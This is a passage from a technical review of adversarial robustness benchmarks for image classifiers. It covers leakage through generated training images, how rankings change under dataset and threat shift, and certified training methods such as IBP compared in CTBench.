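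A generator trained only on the training set can't leak information about an independent test set, because its output depends only on the training images and random numbers. Wang and colleagues used no outside data for their CIFAR generators. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023), which reuses their generated CIFAR-10 images, also describes the generator as trained only on the training set.

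Leakage could still enter in two ways, the first of which is overlap between the training and test sets. *Do We Train on Test Data?* (2019) found that 3.3% of CIFAR-10 test images and 10% of CIFAR-100 test images have near-duplicates in the training set. A generator that copies its training images would also produce near-copies of some test images. Copying does happen when the training set is small. *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (2022) found that most pictures from a diffusion model trained on 300 images were extremely similar to one of those images.

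But overlap can explain only a small part of the gain on CIFAR-10. The 3.3% amounts to 330 test images, and a network with 57% robust accuracy would typically fail on about 140 of them. Even if training on generated copies corrected all of these failures, the score would rise by 1.4 points, far less than the 13.6-point rise from 57.14% to 70.69%. If the duplicate rate were 8%, a figure the same paper attributes to Recht and colleagues, the limit would be 3.4 points. The real effect should be smaller still, because models trained without generated images also see the original duplicates.

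Information about the test set can also reach the synthetic data through researchers, who may choose a generator, filter or mixing ratio by looking at test results. Gowal and colleagues, for example, compared four generators partly by how close their output came to the test set. This is ordinary reuse of the test set, and a choice among four options carries very little information about its 10,000 images.

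Leakage deserves a closer look in Wang and colleagues' results on TinyImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet. They obtained 23.40% robust accuracy with images from a generator trained only on TinyImageNet's training set, and 31.30% in a run of the same length with images from a generator trained on the full ImageNet. The second generator had learned from many more real photographs of the same classes, possibly including some of the test pictures.

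### What each finding can show

Generating more images should produce closer matches to the test set simply because they cover the range of possible images more densely. Fifty million generated images are a thousand times as many as the original training set contains. As a rough guide, if images varied in 20 independent directions, having a thousand times as many would shorten the typical distance from a test image to its nearest match by about 29%.

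Gowal and colleagues removed this effect by comparing sets of equal size. They took 10,000 images from each generator and found each image's nearest neighbour among the training images, test images and other generated images. For their diffusion model, the neighbour was a training image in 29.29% of cases and a test image in 29.17%. The difference is 12 images out of 10,000, far less than chance would usually produce. So the generator neither copied its training images on a large scale nor produced images unusually close to the test set. For *mixup*, a method that blends pairs of training images, the neighbour was a training image in 90.34% of cases and a test image in 3.91%. The test covered the older diffusion model, not EDM, and a sample of 10,000 could miss copies that are rare but would still be numerous among 50 million images.

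The link between similarity and robustness is also ambiguous, because closeness to real images helps even when nobody consults the test set. Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, proved a general version of this. Let Rob(h, D) be the average distance from an image in distribution D to the nearest input that classifier h gets wrong. If D is the distribution of real images and D̃ that of generated ones, with the classes equally common in both, then

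|Rob(h, D̃) − Rob(h, D)| ≤ cwd(D, D̃)

The right-hand side is the conditional Wasserstein distance. It is the smallest average distance that the generated images in a class would have to move for their distribution to match that of the real images in the class, averaged over all classes. The inequality, which does not involve any test images, implies that the closer the two distributions are, the less robustness a classifier can lose when it goes from generated to real images.

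They also tested the idea on individual images. They trained a network to tell real CIFAR-10 images from generated ones while an attacker slightly altered both, then used its output to score six million generated images by how real they seemed. They sorted these into ten equal groups and trained a small classifier on each group together with the real training images. Robust accuracy differed by up to 4 points between the group closest to real images and the group furthest from them. The scoring network had learned from training images, so closeness was linked to robustness even though no one had selected images for their similarity to the test set.

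However, this kind of selection has modest effects. When Sehwag and colleagues kept the best 10 million of 15 million images, robust accuracy was 0.1 to 0.7 points higher than with 10 million random ones. Pan and colleagues describe a much larger effect, in which 1% of the images works as well as all of them, although discarding a third of a set is a much milder selection than discarding 99%.

Pan and colleagues' ablation is their most striking finding and the hardest to interpret. If the full set has 50 million images, the most similar 1% is 500,000, or 50 for every test image. Selecting them requires looking at the test set, which ordinary training cannot do. The score of a model trained on them therefore no longer estimates how well it would do on new photographs.

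The full set contains the same 500,000 images, so every leading model trains on them anyway, as Pan and colleagues could point out. But the full set also contains another 500,000 images that would be the most similar to some other test set, and if coverage is the explanation, the model would do equally well on that test set.

Part of the result may also be unrelated to similarity. Wang and colleagues' WideResNet-28-10 scored 67.17% when trained with 50 million generated images, and 63.96% when trained for half as long with one million. A network trained without generated images scores about 54%, so the one million images, chosen without reference to the test images, gave about three quarters of the gain. The useful baseline for the most similar 1% is therefore a random 1% with the same training time.

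### An experiment to separate the two

A variant of the 1% ablation could distinguish the explanations without new photographs. Researchers would split the 10,000 test images at random into halves A and B, keeping near-duplicates together. They would train one model on the 1% of generated images most similar to A and another on the 1% most similar to B, then attack both models on all the test images. Each test image would then have one result from the model trained on images selected to resemble its own half and one from the other model.

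| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Both models do equally well on both halves, and better than a model trained on a random 1% | The selection finds pictures that are useful in general, which is coverage |
| Each model does better on its own half | The selection passes on information about particular test images |
| Both models do no better than one trained on a random 1% | Similarity to test images matters little |

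If the two models disagree on 15% of images, as pairs of ordinary ImageNet classifiers do on average, the standard error of the comparison is about 0.4 points. Differences between training runs would add little to this error, since five runs of one of Wang and colleagues' recipes had a standard deviation of 0.12 points. The comparison would therefore detect an advantage of one or two points on a model's own half.

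This would explain the ablation, but it wouldn't show whether ordinary training benefits from leakage. To test that, a team would have to set aside 10,000 of the 50,000 training images before training the generator, remove near-duplicates from all the sets, train a robust model in the usual way, and compare its robust accuracy on the held-out images and the official test images. If the benefit comes from coverage, the two scores should match. A clearly higher score on the official images would point to leakage or to years of choices based on those images. Fresh CIFAR-10 test sets allow an easier version of this check, though distribution shift can also lower scores on them.

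On current evidence, coverage is the better explanation for most of the gain. The generator was not trained on the test images, so its output can't depend on them. Known duplicates are too few to account for the gain, and the one comparison that used sets of equal size found no bias toward the test set.

### How far more data can go

If coverage explains the gain, more and better generated images should keep raising robust accuracy, with diminishing returns. Bartoldson and colleagues measured this by training WideResNets with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million generated images of varying quality. They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the overall statistics of generated and real images' features and is zero for a perfect match. One of their formulas for the loss L on attacked test images is

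L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. For a perfect generator, the fitted values are A = 6.69, α = 0.24, B = 9.89, β = 0.23 and E = 0.48. Doubling the network or the data shrinks the corresponding term by about 15%. E remains however large both become. A less than perfect generator raises E and slightly lowers B.

Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a line that converts loss into accuracy, 1.2575 − 0.7496 L. With 366 million weights, 500 million training images (some repeated) and their best generator, the formulas give an accuracy of about 74%, close to the leading model's score of 73.71%. With unlimited weights and images, they give 84% for that generator and 90% for a perfect one. A second formula that fits the data about as well gives 87% for the perfect generator, so the limit is uncertain by at least a few points. These fits use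 accuracies measured with a somewhat weaker attack than AutoAttack, and AutoAttack gives scores about one point lower.

Nobody is likely to reach the limit by scaling alone. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance on this task would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as they used for their record model.

### Attacked images that no longer show their label

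A limit near 90% could reflect a flaw in the formula, so Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had defeated their best model. Three members of the team classified the attacked versions and then the originals, and GPT-4 classified the attacked versions as a fourth rater. The team counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In some, the raters could make out no clear object. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the human raters saw the same wrong object as the network, such as a dog where the original showed a horse.

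Assuming people would have recognised all 7,371 images that the network classified correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. Researchers chose the limit of 8/255 to keep the correct label the same, but the label apparently changes for about 7% of the test images.

The close match between 90.46% and the formula's 90% gives the formula only limited support. The raters were three colleagues who knew the project, and they misidentified more than a tenth of the 2,629 images even in unaltered form, because CIFAR-10 pictures are tiny and often unclear. About a third of the human shortfall is therefore unrelated to the attack, and a network would not necessarily make the same errors. The count of 727 is a better estimate of how many images the attack ruins, and it puts the highest meaningful score at about 93%. That figure is also approximate, because the attack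 would produce different images against another network.

A model could in principle score higher, since the attacked image differs from the original by at most 8/255 per colour value. But it would have to label pictures "horse" when people see a dog in them. A score of 95% on this leaderboard would be a reason to check for gradient masking or leakage before accepting the result.

The ceiling matters little for the present ranking because the leaders are almost 20 points below it, and correcting for it could do more harm. Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing 727 invalid images from the benchmark, which raises their own model's score from 73.71% to 79.49%. They chose these images from the ones their model got wrong, so it loses no correct answers. Suppose a rival also scored 73.71% but got a third of those images right. Its score would rise only to 76.9%, turning a tie into a gap of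 2.6 points, larger than any gap between neighbours in the top ten. To make the correction fair, people would need to inspect every model's attacked images separately.

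## How empirically robust models rank on other datasets and against other attacks

A high rank on RobustBench is weak evidence of general robustness unless models keep roughly the same order on other images and against other attacks. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is the largest test of this, with 706 robust models. The order stayed mostly the same on other images, but changed much more against attacks other than small ℓ∞ or ℓ2 perturbations.

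### How OODRobustBench works

Of the 706 models, 396 were adversarially trained for the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ task, 239 for the CIFAR-10 ℓ2 task and 56 for the ImageNet ℓ∞ task. The other 15 were trained against other attacks or against corruptions. Li and colleagues took 103 of the models from RobustBench and 84 from other published work, and trained the rest themselves.

They tested each model in two ways. For *dataset shift*, they kept the attack the same and changed the images. They used four alternative test sets for each dataset and the 15 standard corruption types at five severities. A model's score is the average of two numbers, its mean robust accuracy on the alternative test sets and its mean robust accuracy on the corrupted images. For *threat shift*, they kept the original test images and used six attacks that most of the models had not met in training:

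- an attack under the same norm with a larger limit (12/255 instead of 8/255 for the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models)
- an attack under the other norm
- StAdv, which moves pixels by small distances
- ReColor, which shifts the colours of the picture
- PPGD and LPA, two attacks that limit the change by LPIPS, a distance between the features a neural network computes from two images, which matches human perception better than ℓp norms do

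This makes 86 attack runs per model and about 60,700 in total, which is too many to do with AutoAttack. Li and colleagues therefore used MM5, which is about 32 times faster. On the RobustBench models, MM5 gave a robust accuracy 0.16 points higher than AutoAttack on average. They also ran both attacks on the shifted images for ten models. MM5's robust accuracies were 0.1 to 0.4 points higher than AutoAttack's, and both attacks ranked the models in the same order.

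Robust accuracy fell a long way under both kinds of shift:

| Models | Average loss under dataset shift | Average loss under threat shift |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 18 points | 18 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 20 points | 42 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 27 points | 22 points |

Strong models lost more percentage points of robust accuracy than weak ones. The best CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ model fell from 70.7% to 40.1%, averaged over both kinds of shift, and one of the weakest fell from 43.3% to 25.0%. Li and colleagues describe this as diminishing returns. But both models lost a little over 40% of their robust accuracy, so the stronger one's accuracy remained about 1.6 times the weaker one's.

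### Robustness on new images

For the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models, robust accuracy on most shifted test sets rises almost linearly with robust accuracy on the original test set. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in shifted scores explained by a straight-line fit, and the slope is the typical gain on the shifted set for each point gained on the original.

| Shifted test set | Slope | R² | Rank correlation |
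|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 (newly collected images) | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10.2 (another new collection) | 0.88 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| CINIC-10 (images from ImageNet) | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10-R (drawings and other renditions) | 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Brightness | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Defocus blur | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Contrast | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
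| Impulse noise | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

This is much stronger evidence than the RobustBench team's early comparison, which covered 39 models and three shifts, according to OODRobustBench's project page. A leaderboard can therefore predict which model will do better on new images, though it predicts the size of the improvement less well. A model that gains ten points on the original test set gains about eight on CIFAR-10.1 but only two or three on CIFAR-10-R.

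For ordinary accuracy on newly collected CIFAR-10 images, Recht and colleagues found a slope well above 1, which they took as a sign that models had not overfitted to the old test images. A slope of 0.82 is not necessarily a sign of overfitting, however, because a harder test can produce slopes above or below 1, depending on the range of the models' original scores. If the difficulty of images follows a normal distribution and the new images are harder by half a standard deviation, models that score between 85% and 95% on the old images would have a slope of about 1.7, and models that score between 25% and 70% would have a slope of about 0.87. Ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 is mostly in the first range and robust accuracy in the second.

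The results also bear on whether synthetic training images leak information about the test set. If they did, models trained on them should lose more on other images than models trained on real photographs. Two WideResNet-70-16 models from Gowal's team allow a rough comparison, one trained with extra photographs and the other with generated images:

| Extra training data | Original test set | Dataset shift | Threat shift |
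|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 66.0% | 42.5% | 34.0% |
| Generated images | 66.2% | 42.7% | 33.6% |

The two models lose the same amount under dataset shift. Half of the score under shift comes from corrupted copies of the original test images, where leaked information might still help, so the comparison could miss a small inflation. Inflation of several points should still have shown up in the other half.

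Adversarial training makes accuracy on the original test set a better predictor of accuracy on shifted images. Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images predicts almost none of the variation in accuracy under Gaussian noise among networks with ordinary training (R² near zero), but the R² is around 0.8 among adversarially trained networks. Li and colleagues attribute this to adversarial training limiting the damage that corruption does, which leaves less room for models to differ. However, the prediction works only when the same measure is used on both sets of images. On CIFAR-10, they found no evident correlation between robust accuracy on the original images and accuracy on shifted images without an attack.

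### Whether weak models inflate the correlation

R² depends on how different the models are. If S is the standard deviation of their original scores, b the slope and s the typical distance of a model from the line, then

R² = b²S² / (b²S² + s²)

Adding very weak models increases S and so raises R², even if the line predicts each model no better than before. If the original scores had a standard deviation of 8 points, an R² of 0.99 on CIFAR-10.1 would mean that models typically lie about 0.7 points from the line. The top ten models have a standard deviation of only 1.8 points, so the same scatter would give them an R² of 0.84.

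Li and colleagues removed clearly inferior models before fitting their lines, and then checked what happened when they removed more. For the CIFAR-10 ℓ2 models, they also repeated the analysis with published models only:

| Shift | R², all models | R², published models only |
|---|---|---|
| All dataset shifts combined | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Impulse noise | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| Shot noise | 0.96 | 0.66 |
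| Gaussian noise | 0.94 | 0.45 |

The team's own models therefore don't explain the close relationship on new images, but they do explain much of it under noise.

The order is less stable at the top of the leaderboard, which readers care about most. Among the ten best CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models, seven of the 45 pairs reverse order under dataset shift, giving a Kendall's tau of 0.69. All seven reversals are among five models with nearly tied shifted scores, between 42.3% and 42.7%. Under threat shift, 14 pairs reverse and one ties, and tau falls to 0.36.

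### Attacks that models have not met

Li and colleagues fitted lines for the six unfamiliar attacks as well. The table gives the R² for each.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models | Published CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models only | CIFAR-10 ℓ2 models | ImageNet ℓ∞ models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same norm, larger limit | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Other norm | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| ReColor | 0.83 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
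| PPGD | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| StAdv | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| LPA | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.01 |

On the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ task, RobustBench's main leaderboard, a model's score barely predicts its resistance to PPGD, StAdv or LPA. Weak models inflate the correlation on this task. When only published models are included, even the R² for ℓ2 attacks drops from 0.74 to 0.46. For ℓ2 models, the same restriction raises the R² for the four non-ℓp attacks to between 0.61 and 0.82. So ℓp robustness can predict resistance to other kinds of attack, but it does so worst on the task that researchers have worked on most.

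A low R² can also mean that an attack defeats nearly every model, which leaves few differences between models to predict. This probably explains part of the result for LPA. When Li and colleagues extended the fitted lines to a hypothetical model with perfect robustness on the original test, LPA had the lowest predicted score of all the shifts on CIFAR-10.

The same extrapolation gives the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models a limit of 52% under threat shift as a whole and 66% under dataset shift. Both limits depend on the lines staying straight far beyond the best current score of about 71%, so they are projections for present methods, not bounds on what is possible.

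### Why HAT fell and HE rose

Li and colleagues rank models under shift by the average of their dataset-shift and threat-shift scores. On the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ task, two models changed rank much more than most.

| Model | Original score | Dataset shift | Threat shift | Original rank | Rank under shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAT, WideResNet-28-10 | 60.9% | 35.1% | 30.2% | 22 | 57 |
| HE, WideResNet-34-20 | 53.8% | 32.4% | 46.2% | 70 | 3 |
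| Plain adversarial training with early stopping, WideResNet-34-20 | 53.5% | 32.0% | 27.8% | 72 | 89 |

HAT is a variant of adversarial training meant to lose less ordinary accuracy. Its robust accuracy fell by 46 points under Gaussian noise, 43 under impulse noise and 38 under shot noise, while the average model lost 9, 12 and 8. The excess loss lowers HAT's dataset-shift score by about 3.3 points, which accounts for its whole shortfall relative to another model that had the same original score and reached 38.5% under dataset shift. Without the excess loss, HAT would have ranked around 30th.

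The collapse may not be inherent to HAT. Li and colleagues found it in only one of four HAT implementations, and on the ℓ2 task a smaller network trained with HAT rose from tenth place to ninth. Still, users of the model that collapsed could not have predicted the collapse from a leaderboard.

Hypersphere embedding (HE) fixes the length of the network's features and last-layer weights, so class scores depend only on the angles between them. Under dataset shift, HE does about as well as plain adversarial training on the same network. Its rise in the rankings comes entirely from threat shift, where it leads by more than 18 points.

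To separate such gains from general strength, Li and colleagues calculate *effective robustness*,

R′(f) = R_ood(f) − β(R_id(f))

where R_id is model f's robust accuracy on the original test, R_ood its robust accuracy under the shift, and β the line fitted to other models. HE scores 16.2 points above the line under threat shift. Three other methods also stand out: MMA at 10.7 points, adaptive smoothing at 9.4 and variation regularisation at 6.6. Li and colleagues consider all four promising, but say that they did not investigate individual methods in detail.

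Attacks that were too weak could explain part of HE's lead. The comparison with AutoAttack covers only ℓp attacks, and HE was not re-tested against stronger versions of the other four. Some of those four maximise the model's error minus a penalty for the size or roughness of the change. A defence that compresses the class scores can shrink the error term relative to the penalty, so that the attack makes smaller changes than the limit allows. Scaling up HE's class scores by a constant factor, which leaves every prediction the same, and running the attacks again would test for this. If accuracy then fell sharply, the original attacks were too weak.

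Two of the other methods, MMA and adaptive smoothing, also call for caution because standard attacks seem to have trouble with them. MMA was one of only two models for which the MM5 and AutoAttack results differed by more than about half a point, so Li and colleagues had to use a stronger attack on it. For adaptive smoothing, MM5 gives 69.5% on the original test, but RobustBench's best known figure is 68.06%. For the three models ranked next to it, the two sources differ by no more than 0.1 points. Neither discrepancy is large enough to explain a lead of nine or ten points.

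HE's high score under ℓp attacks looks sound, and its resistance to other attacks may also be real. Until someone tests it against adaptive versions of those other attacks, third place is best treated as an upper bound on its rank.

### MultiRobustBench and the worst case

In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) tested fewer models against many more attacks. They ran nine types of attack at 20 strengths each on 16 CIFAR-10 models. The types are ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, StAdv, ReColor, a combination of PPGD and LPA, two attacks on the JPEG encoding of the image, and an elastic attack that warps the image smoothly.

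Some attacks are harder to resist than others, so Dai and colleagues compare each model with a specialist. For an attack P, let acc(h, P) be the robust accuracy of model h, and let acc*(P) be the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on that very attack. The *competitiveness ratio* comes in an average and a worst-case version:

CR_avg(h) = 100 × average over P of acc(h, P) / acc*(P)

CR_worst(h) = 100 × minimum over P of acc(h, P) / acc*(P)

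Both are calculated over the 180 attacks and the case of no attack. A score of 100 means the model does as well as the specialists. A larger network can score above 100 because the specialists are small.

A model trained on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together had the best average score, 67.76. The best worst-case score was 3.30, so every model faced at least one attack that reduced its accuracy to about 3% or less, compared with 10% for random guessing among ten classes.

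The models also rank differently on the two scores. The top three by worst-case score were fourth, fifth and sixth by average score, and had the lowest accuracy on unaltered images.

The worst-case result depends heavily on the range of attack strengths. Dai and colleagues raised the ℓ∞ limit to about 25/255, three times the usual 8/255, and the ℓ2 limit to 2.5, five times the usual 0.5. Only 6 of the 20 ℓ∞ strengths and 4 of the 20 ℓ2 strengths are within the usual limits. As an attack grows stronger, any useful model's accuracy will eventually fall to near 0%, but the specialist's need not fall below about 10%, because it can learn to give the same answer for every image. Extending the range can therefore push CR_worst towards zero for almost any model, and can never raise it.

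CR_worst is an odd measure because a model that always answers "cat" would lead the worst-case leaderboard by a factor of three. Such a model is right on 10% of images under any attack. An ordinary ResNet-18 scores about 95% without an attack, so the "cat" model's lowest ratio would be about 10/95 and its CR_worst about 10.5. Dai and colleagues observed something similar during training, when the worst-case score of their ℓ∞ models started near the level of guessing and dropped within the first 50 epochs.

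Very large changes may also leave an image with no clear correct label. Bartoldson and colleagues found that AutoAttack at 8/255 made about 7% of CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable or ambiguous, and 25/255 is likely to do the same to many more.

Large ℓp changes are only part of the problem. Elastic attacks were among the hardest for all the models, and the best average score against them was 38.48. Elastic attacks also determined the worst-case score of the models that Dai and colleagues trained on LPIPS attacks. Dai and colleagues give no worst-case score for small changes alone, so their result doesn't show that every model fails badly against changes a person would barely notice.

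The average score is less sensitive to these choices but still disagrees with RobustBench. Larger networks usually rank higher on RobustBench, but Dai and colleagues tested four sizes of ResNet and found that the two smaller ones generally scored better across all the attacks. OODRobustBench contains a similar result. In one family of CIFAR-10 models, a network with 415 million weights had a robust accuracy of 64.8% on the original test, which used the attack it was trained on, compared with 60.9% for one with 36 million. Under threat shift, which used other attacks, the scores were 33.9% and 33.6%.

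### Perturbation size and robustness curves

A leaderboard fixes one perturbation limit for each task. A *robustness curve* plots a model's robust accuracy against the limit, and when two models' curves cross, their ranking depends on which limit the leaderboard uses. Dong, Fu and colleagues recommended such curves in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification* (2020) because they found that models' relative robustness can change with the attack's settings.

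A modest change in the perturbation limit makes little difference to how adversarially trained models compare. In OODRobustBench, scores at 8/255 predict scores at 12/255 with an R² of 0.98, or 0.91 among published models only.

Curves cross more clearly under random noise. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares 13 training methods under such noise, using 229 models trained on seven datasets. Its main measure, *probabilistic robustness*, is the chance that a correct prediction stays correct when random noise changes each colour value by up to a limit γ. Because this measure excludes images that the model gets wrong without noise, multiplying it by ordinary accuracy gives roughly the share of all test images that the model still classifies correctly under noise. The table shows this share for four ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10.

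| Training | γ = 0.03 | γ = 0.08 | γ = 0.10 | γ = 0.12 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.6% | 72.3% | 58.5% | 44.6% | 0.0% |
| With uniform noise | 93.3% | 85.6% | 77.5% | 66.4% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.5% | 82.1% | 81.0% | 79.5% | 46.3% |
| AT-PR | 86.1% | 84.7% | 83.8% | 82.4% | 44.0% |

AT-PR is a form of adversarial training designed for probabilistic robustness. At γ = 0.03 (close to 8/255), the network trained with noise does best, and even the ordinary network beats both adversarially trained ones. The order reverses at γ = 0.10.

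Zhang and colleagues reach a different conclusion at small noise levels because they measure the share of a network's correct predictions that stay correct under noise. At γ = 0.03, that share is 99.63% for the PGD network and 97.64% for the ordinary network, so the PGD network does better by this measure. They argue that resisting noise on an image the model already gets wrong is not meaningful robustness. That is a fair definition, but it leaves out the eleven points of ordinary accuracy lost through PGD training in this case. Someone choosing a model for slightly noisy pictures would want to know its total accuracy on them.

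Among the seven adversarial methods in the same experiment, the top-ranked method depends on the attack. MART is first under a 10-step PGD attack, ALP under a 20-step one, and CLP under AutoAttack. AT-PR comes last under AutoAttack but first in probabilistic robustness at γ = 0.03. The two rankings are nearly opposite, with a Kendall's tau of −0.76. The reversal matters little in practice, since the seven probabilistic scores all lie between 99.27% and 99.68%. The AutoAttack scores vary more, from 44.0% to 49.1%.

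### The same method on different tasks

Researchers have to train a new model on another dataset to learn whether a training method that does well on CIFAR-10 also does well there, because testing the CIFAR-10 model on shifted CIFAR-10 images doesn't show this. There is much less evidence from retraining than from tests on shifted images.

Methods do seem to carry over between the two CIFAR-10 threat models. Eight entries in OODRobustBench's main results have a counterpart trained with the same method for the other norm:

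| Method | ℓ∞ score | ℓ2 score |
|---|---|---|
| Better Diffusion Models, WideResNet-70-16 | 70.7% | 85.0% |
| Better Diffusion Models, WideResNet-28-10 | 67.3% | 83.7% |
| Improved data augmentation, WideResNet-70-16 | 66.7% | 82.4% |
| Tuned adversarial training, WideResNet-70-16 | 66.0% | 80.6% |
| PORT | 62.7% | 77.3% |
| HAT | 60.9% | 76.1% |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 60.1% | 73.7% |
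| Plain adversarial training with early stopping | 53.5% | 67.7% |

The order is identical in both columns, so tau is 1. The last four methods used different networks for the two tasks, so the agreement doesn't depend on using the same architecture. However, the dataset is the same, and the scores are far enough apart that small differences between methods couldn't easily reverse the order.

Direct comparisons between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are rarer. Li and colleagues compared MM5 with other attacks on ten models, which include two training methods tested on both datasets. Under AutoAttack, multi-step adversarial training beat a faster one-step version by 49.3% to 43.2% on CIFAR-10 and by 29.2% to 26.3% on ImageNet. This is the expected order, but it comes from only one pair of methods. MultiRobustBench covers only CIFAR-10, because running 180 attacks on ImageNet models would take too much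 computation.

Other comparisons give reason to expect the ranking to change. Generated images helped Gowal and colleagues much less on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, so methods that rely on such images should fall in the ranking on ImageNet. For the four recipes compared earlier, the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 rankings had a tau of just 0.33.

Architecture affects how well a ranking carries over even within ImageNet. In OODRobustBench, one vision transformer, ViT-B, rose from 14th place to eighth under shift. In a comparison of four architectures from a single study, another ViT-B had the highest effective robustness under both dataset and threat shift, although two of the others had robust accuracies about ten points higher on the original test. Those two still led it by about 3.5 points on shifted images, roughly a third of their original lead. A developer who chose between the architectures by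 their ImageNet leaderboard scores would therefore still have picked the more robust model under shift.

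## How certified models rank across datasets, radii and corruptions

A stronger attack can lower a model's empirical robust accuracy, but it can't lower certified accuracy if the proofs are correct. Rankings by certified accuracy should therefore avoid the problem of weak attacks, which caused many early defences to be misranked. Certified rankings still depend on the dataset, the perturbation limit (called the *radius* in work on certification), the verifier, and how much effort researchers spend tuning each method.

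### Interval bound propagation

Most methods for training certifiable networks build on interval bound propagation (IBP), which passes a range of possible values through the network instead of a single value. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025), in *CTBench*, a benchmark of certified training methods, illustrate it with a tiny network:

y = 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose an attacker may set each input anywhere between −1 and 1. Then:

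1. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between −2 and 2.
2. After the ReLU, the value lies between 0 and 2.
3. The output y lies between 0 and 2, so no attack can make it negative.

In a classifier, y would be the score of the correct class minus the score of a rival class. A lower bound above zero for every rival proves the image is safe. For a full layer with weights W and bias b, a box of values with centre c and half-width r becomes a box with centre Wc + b and half-width |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights.

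These bounds are quick to compute but can be very loose. For example, if a network has two identical neurons, h₁ = h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), and outputs 1 + h₁ − h₂, its output is always 1. But IBP treats the neurons as independent, each between 0 and 2, so it bounds the output only between −1 and 3 and fails to prove that it is positive. Such errors grow with every layer.

IBP training minimises the loss at the worst point of the final box, so the network learns weights that keep the boxes small. This makes proofs easy but costs a lot of ordinary accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Mao and colleagues measured 48.51% on unaltered images for an IBP network and 91.27% for the same network with ordinary training. Later methods loosen the constraint in different ways:

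- CROWN-IBP uses IBP for the inner layers but computes tighter, linear bounds for the final output.
- SABR runs a PGD attack to find a damaging point, and applies IBP only to a small box around it.
- TAPS applies IBP to the first part of the network and a PGD attack to the rest. IBP overestimates the worst case and PGD underestimates it, so the errors partly cancel.
- STAPS applies TAPS to SABR's small box.
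- MTL-IBP minimises a weighted average of two losses, αL_IBP + (1 − α)L_PGD.

The last four no longer train on a valid bound, since their estimate of the worst case can be too low. That doesn't weaken the final certificates, because a separate verifier checks the finished network.

### What equal tuning does to the claimed progress

Certification takes so much computation that new papers usually copied older methods' scores from earlier papers, even when the verifier and time limit differed. Mao and colleagues instead trained all six methods themselves. They used one codebase, one seven-layer convolutional network, a common training schedule for each task, and one verifier, MN-BaB, with up to 1,000 seconds per image. They tuned every method's settings and corrected faults in how earlier code handled batch normalisation, a step that rescales the values inside a network.

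At large perturbation radii, most of the newer methods' lead over IBP disappeared when all the methods were tuned equally. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, at a radius of 0.3, published results gave IBP a certified error of 6.90% and the best newer methods 6.38%. With equal tuning, the figures were 6.20% and 6.05%, which cut the lead from 52 images out of 10,000 to 15. Any two of the six networks disagree on about 163 images on average, so the gap between two networks has a standard error of 13 images, and the remaining lead could easily be chance.

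| Task | Best newer method's lead over IBP, published | With equal tuning |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.52 points | 0.15 points |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.47 points | 0.13 points |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 10.39 points | 8.42 points |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 8.22 points | 7.91 points |

Unequal tuning therefore accounted for about 70% of the claimed lead at the two large radii, but for less than a fifth of it at the two small ones. The tuned settings suggest that the newer methods have little room to beat IBP at large radii because they work best there when they resemble it. On CIFAR-10, the best weight on the IBP loss in MTL-IBP rose from 0.01 at 2/255 to 0.5 at 8/255, and SABR's best box grew from a tenth to seven tenths of the full size.

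The published scores also benefited because, according to Mao and colleagues, earlier papers trained each model with three random seeds and reported only the best result. This raises a score by about 0.85 standard deviations on average. The main results in CTBench come from a single fixed seed.

### From CIFAR-10 to TinyImageNet

The six methods make it possible to compare rankings across tasks. The table gives their certified accuracy in CTBench, with ranks in brackets.

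| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTL-IBP | 64.41% (1) | 35.41% (1) | 27.73% (1) |
| STAPS | 64.21% (2) | 35.11% (5) | 22.31% (2) |
| SABR | 63.61% (3) | 35.34% (2) | 20.96% (5) |
| TAPS | 61.27% (4) | 35.25% (4) | 21.58% (4) |
| CROWN-IBP | 57.11% (5) | 32.59% (6) | 22.14% (3) |
| IBP | 55.99% (6) | 35.28% (3) | 19.82% (6) |

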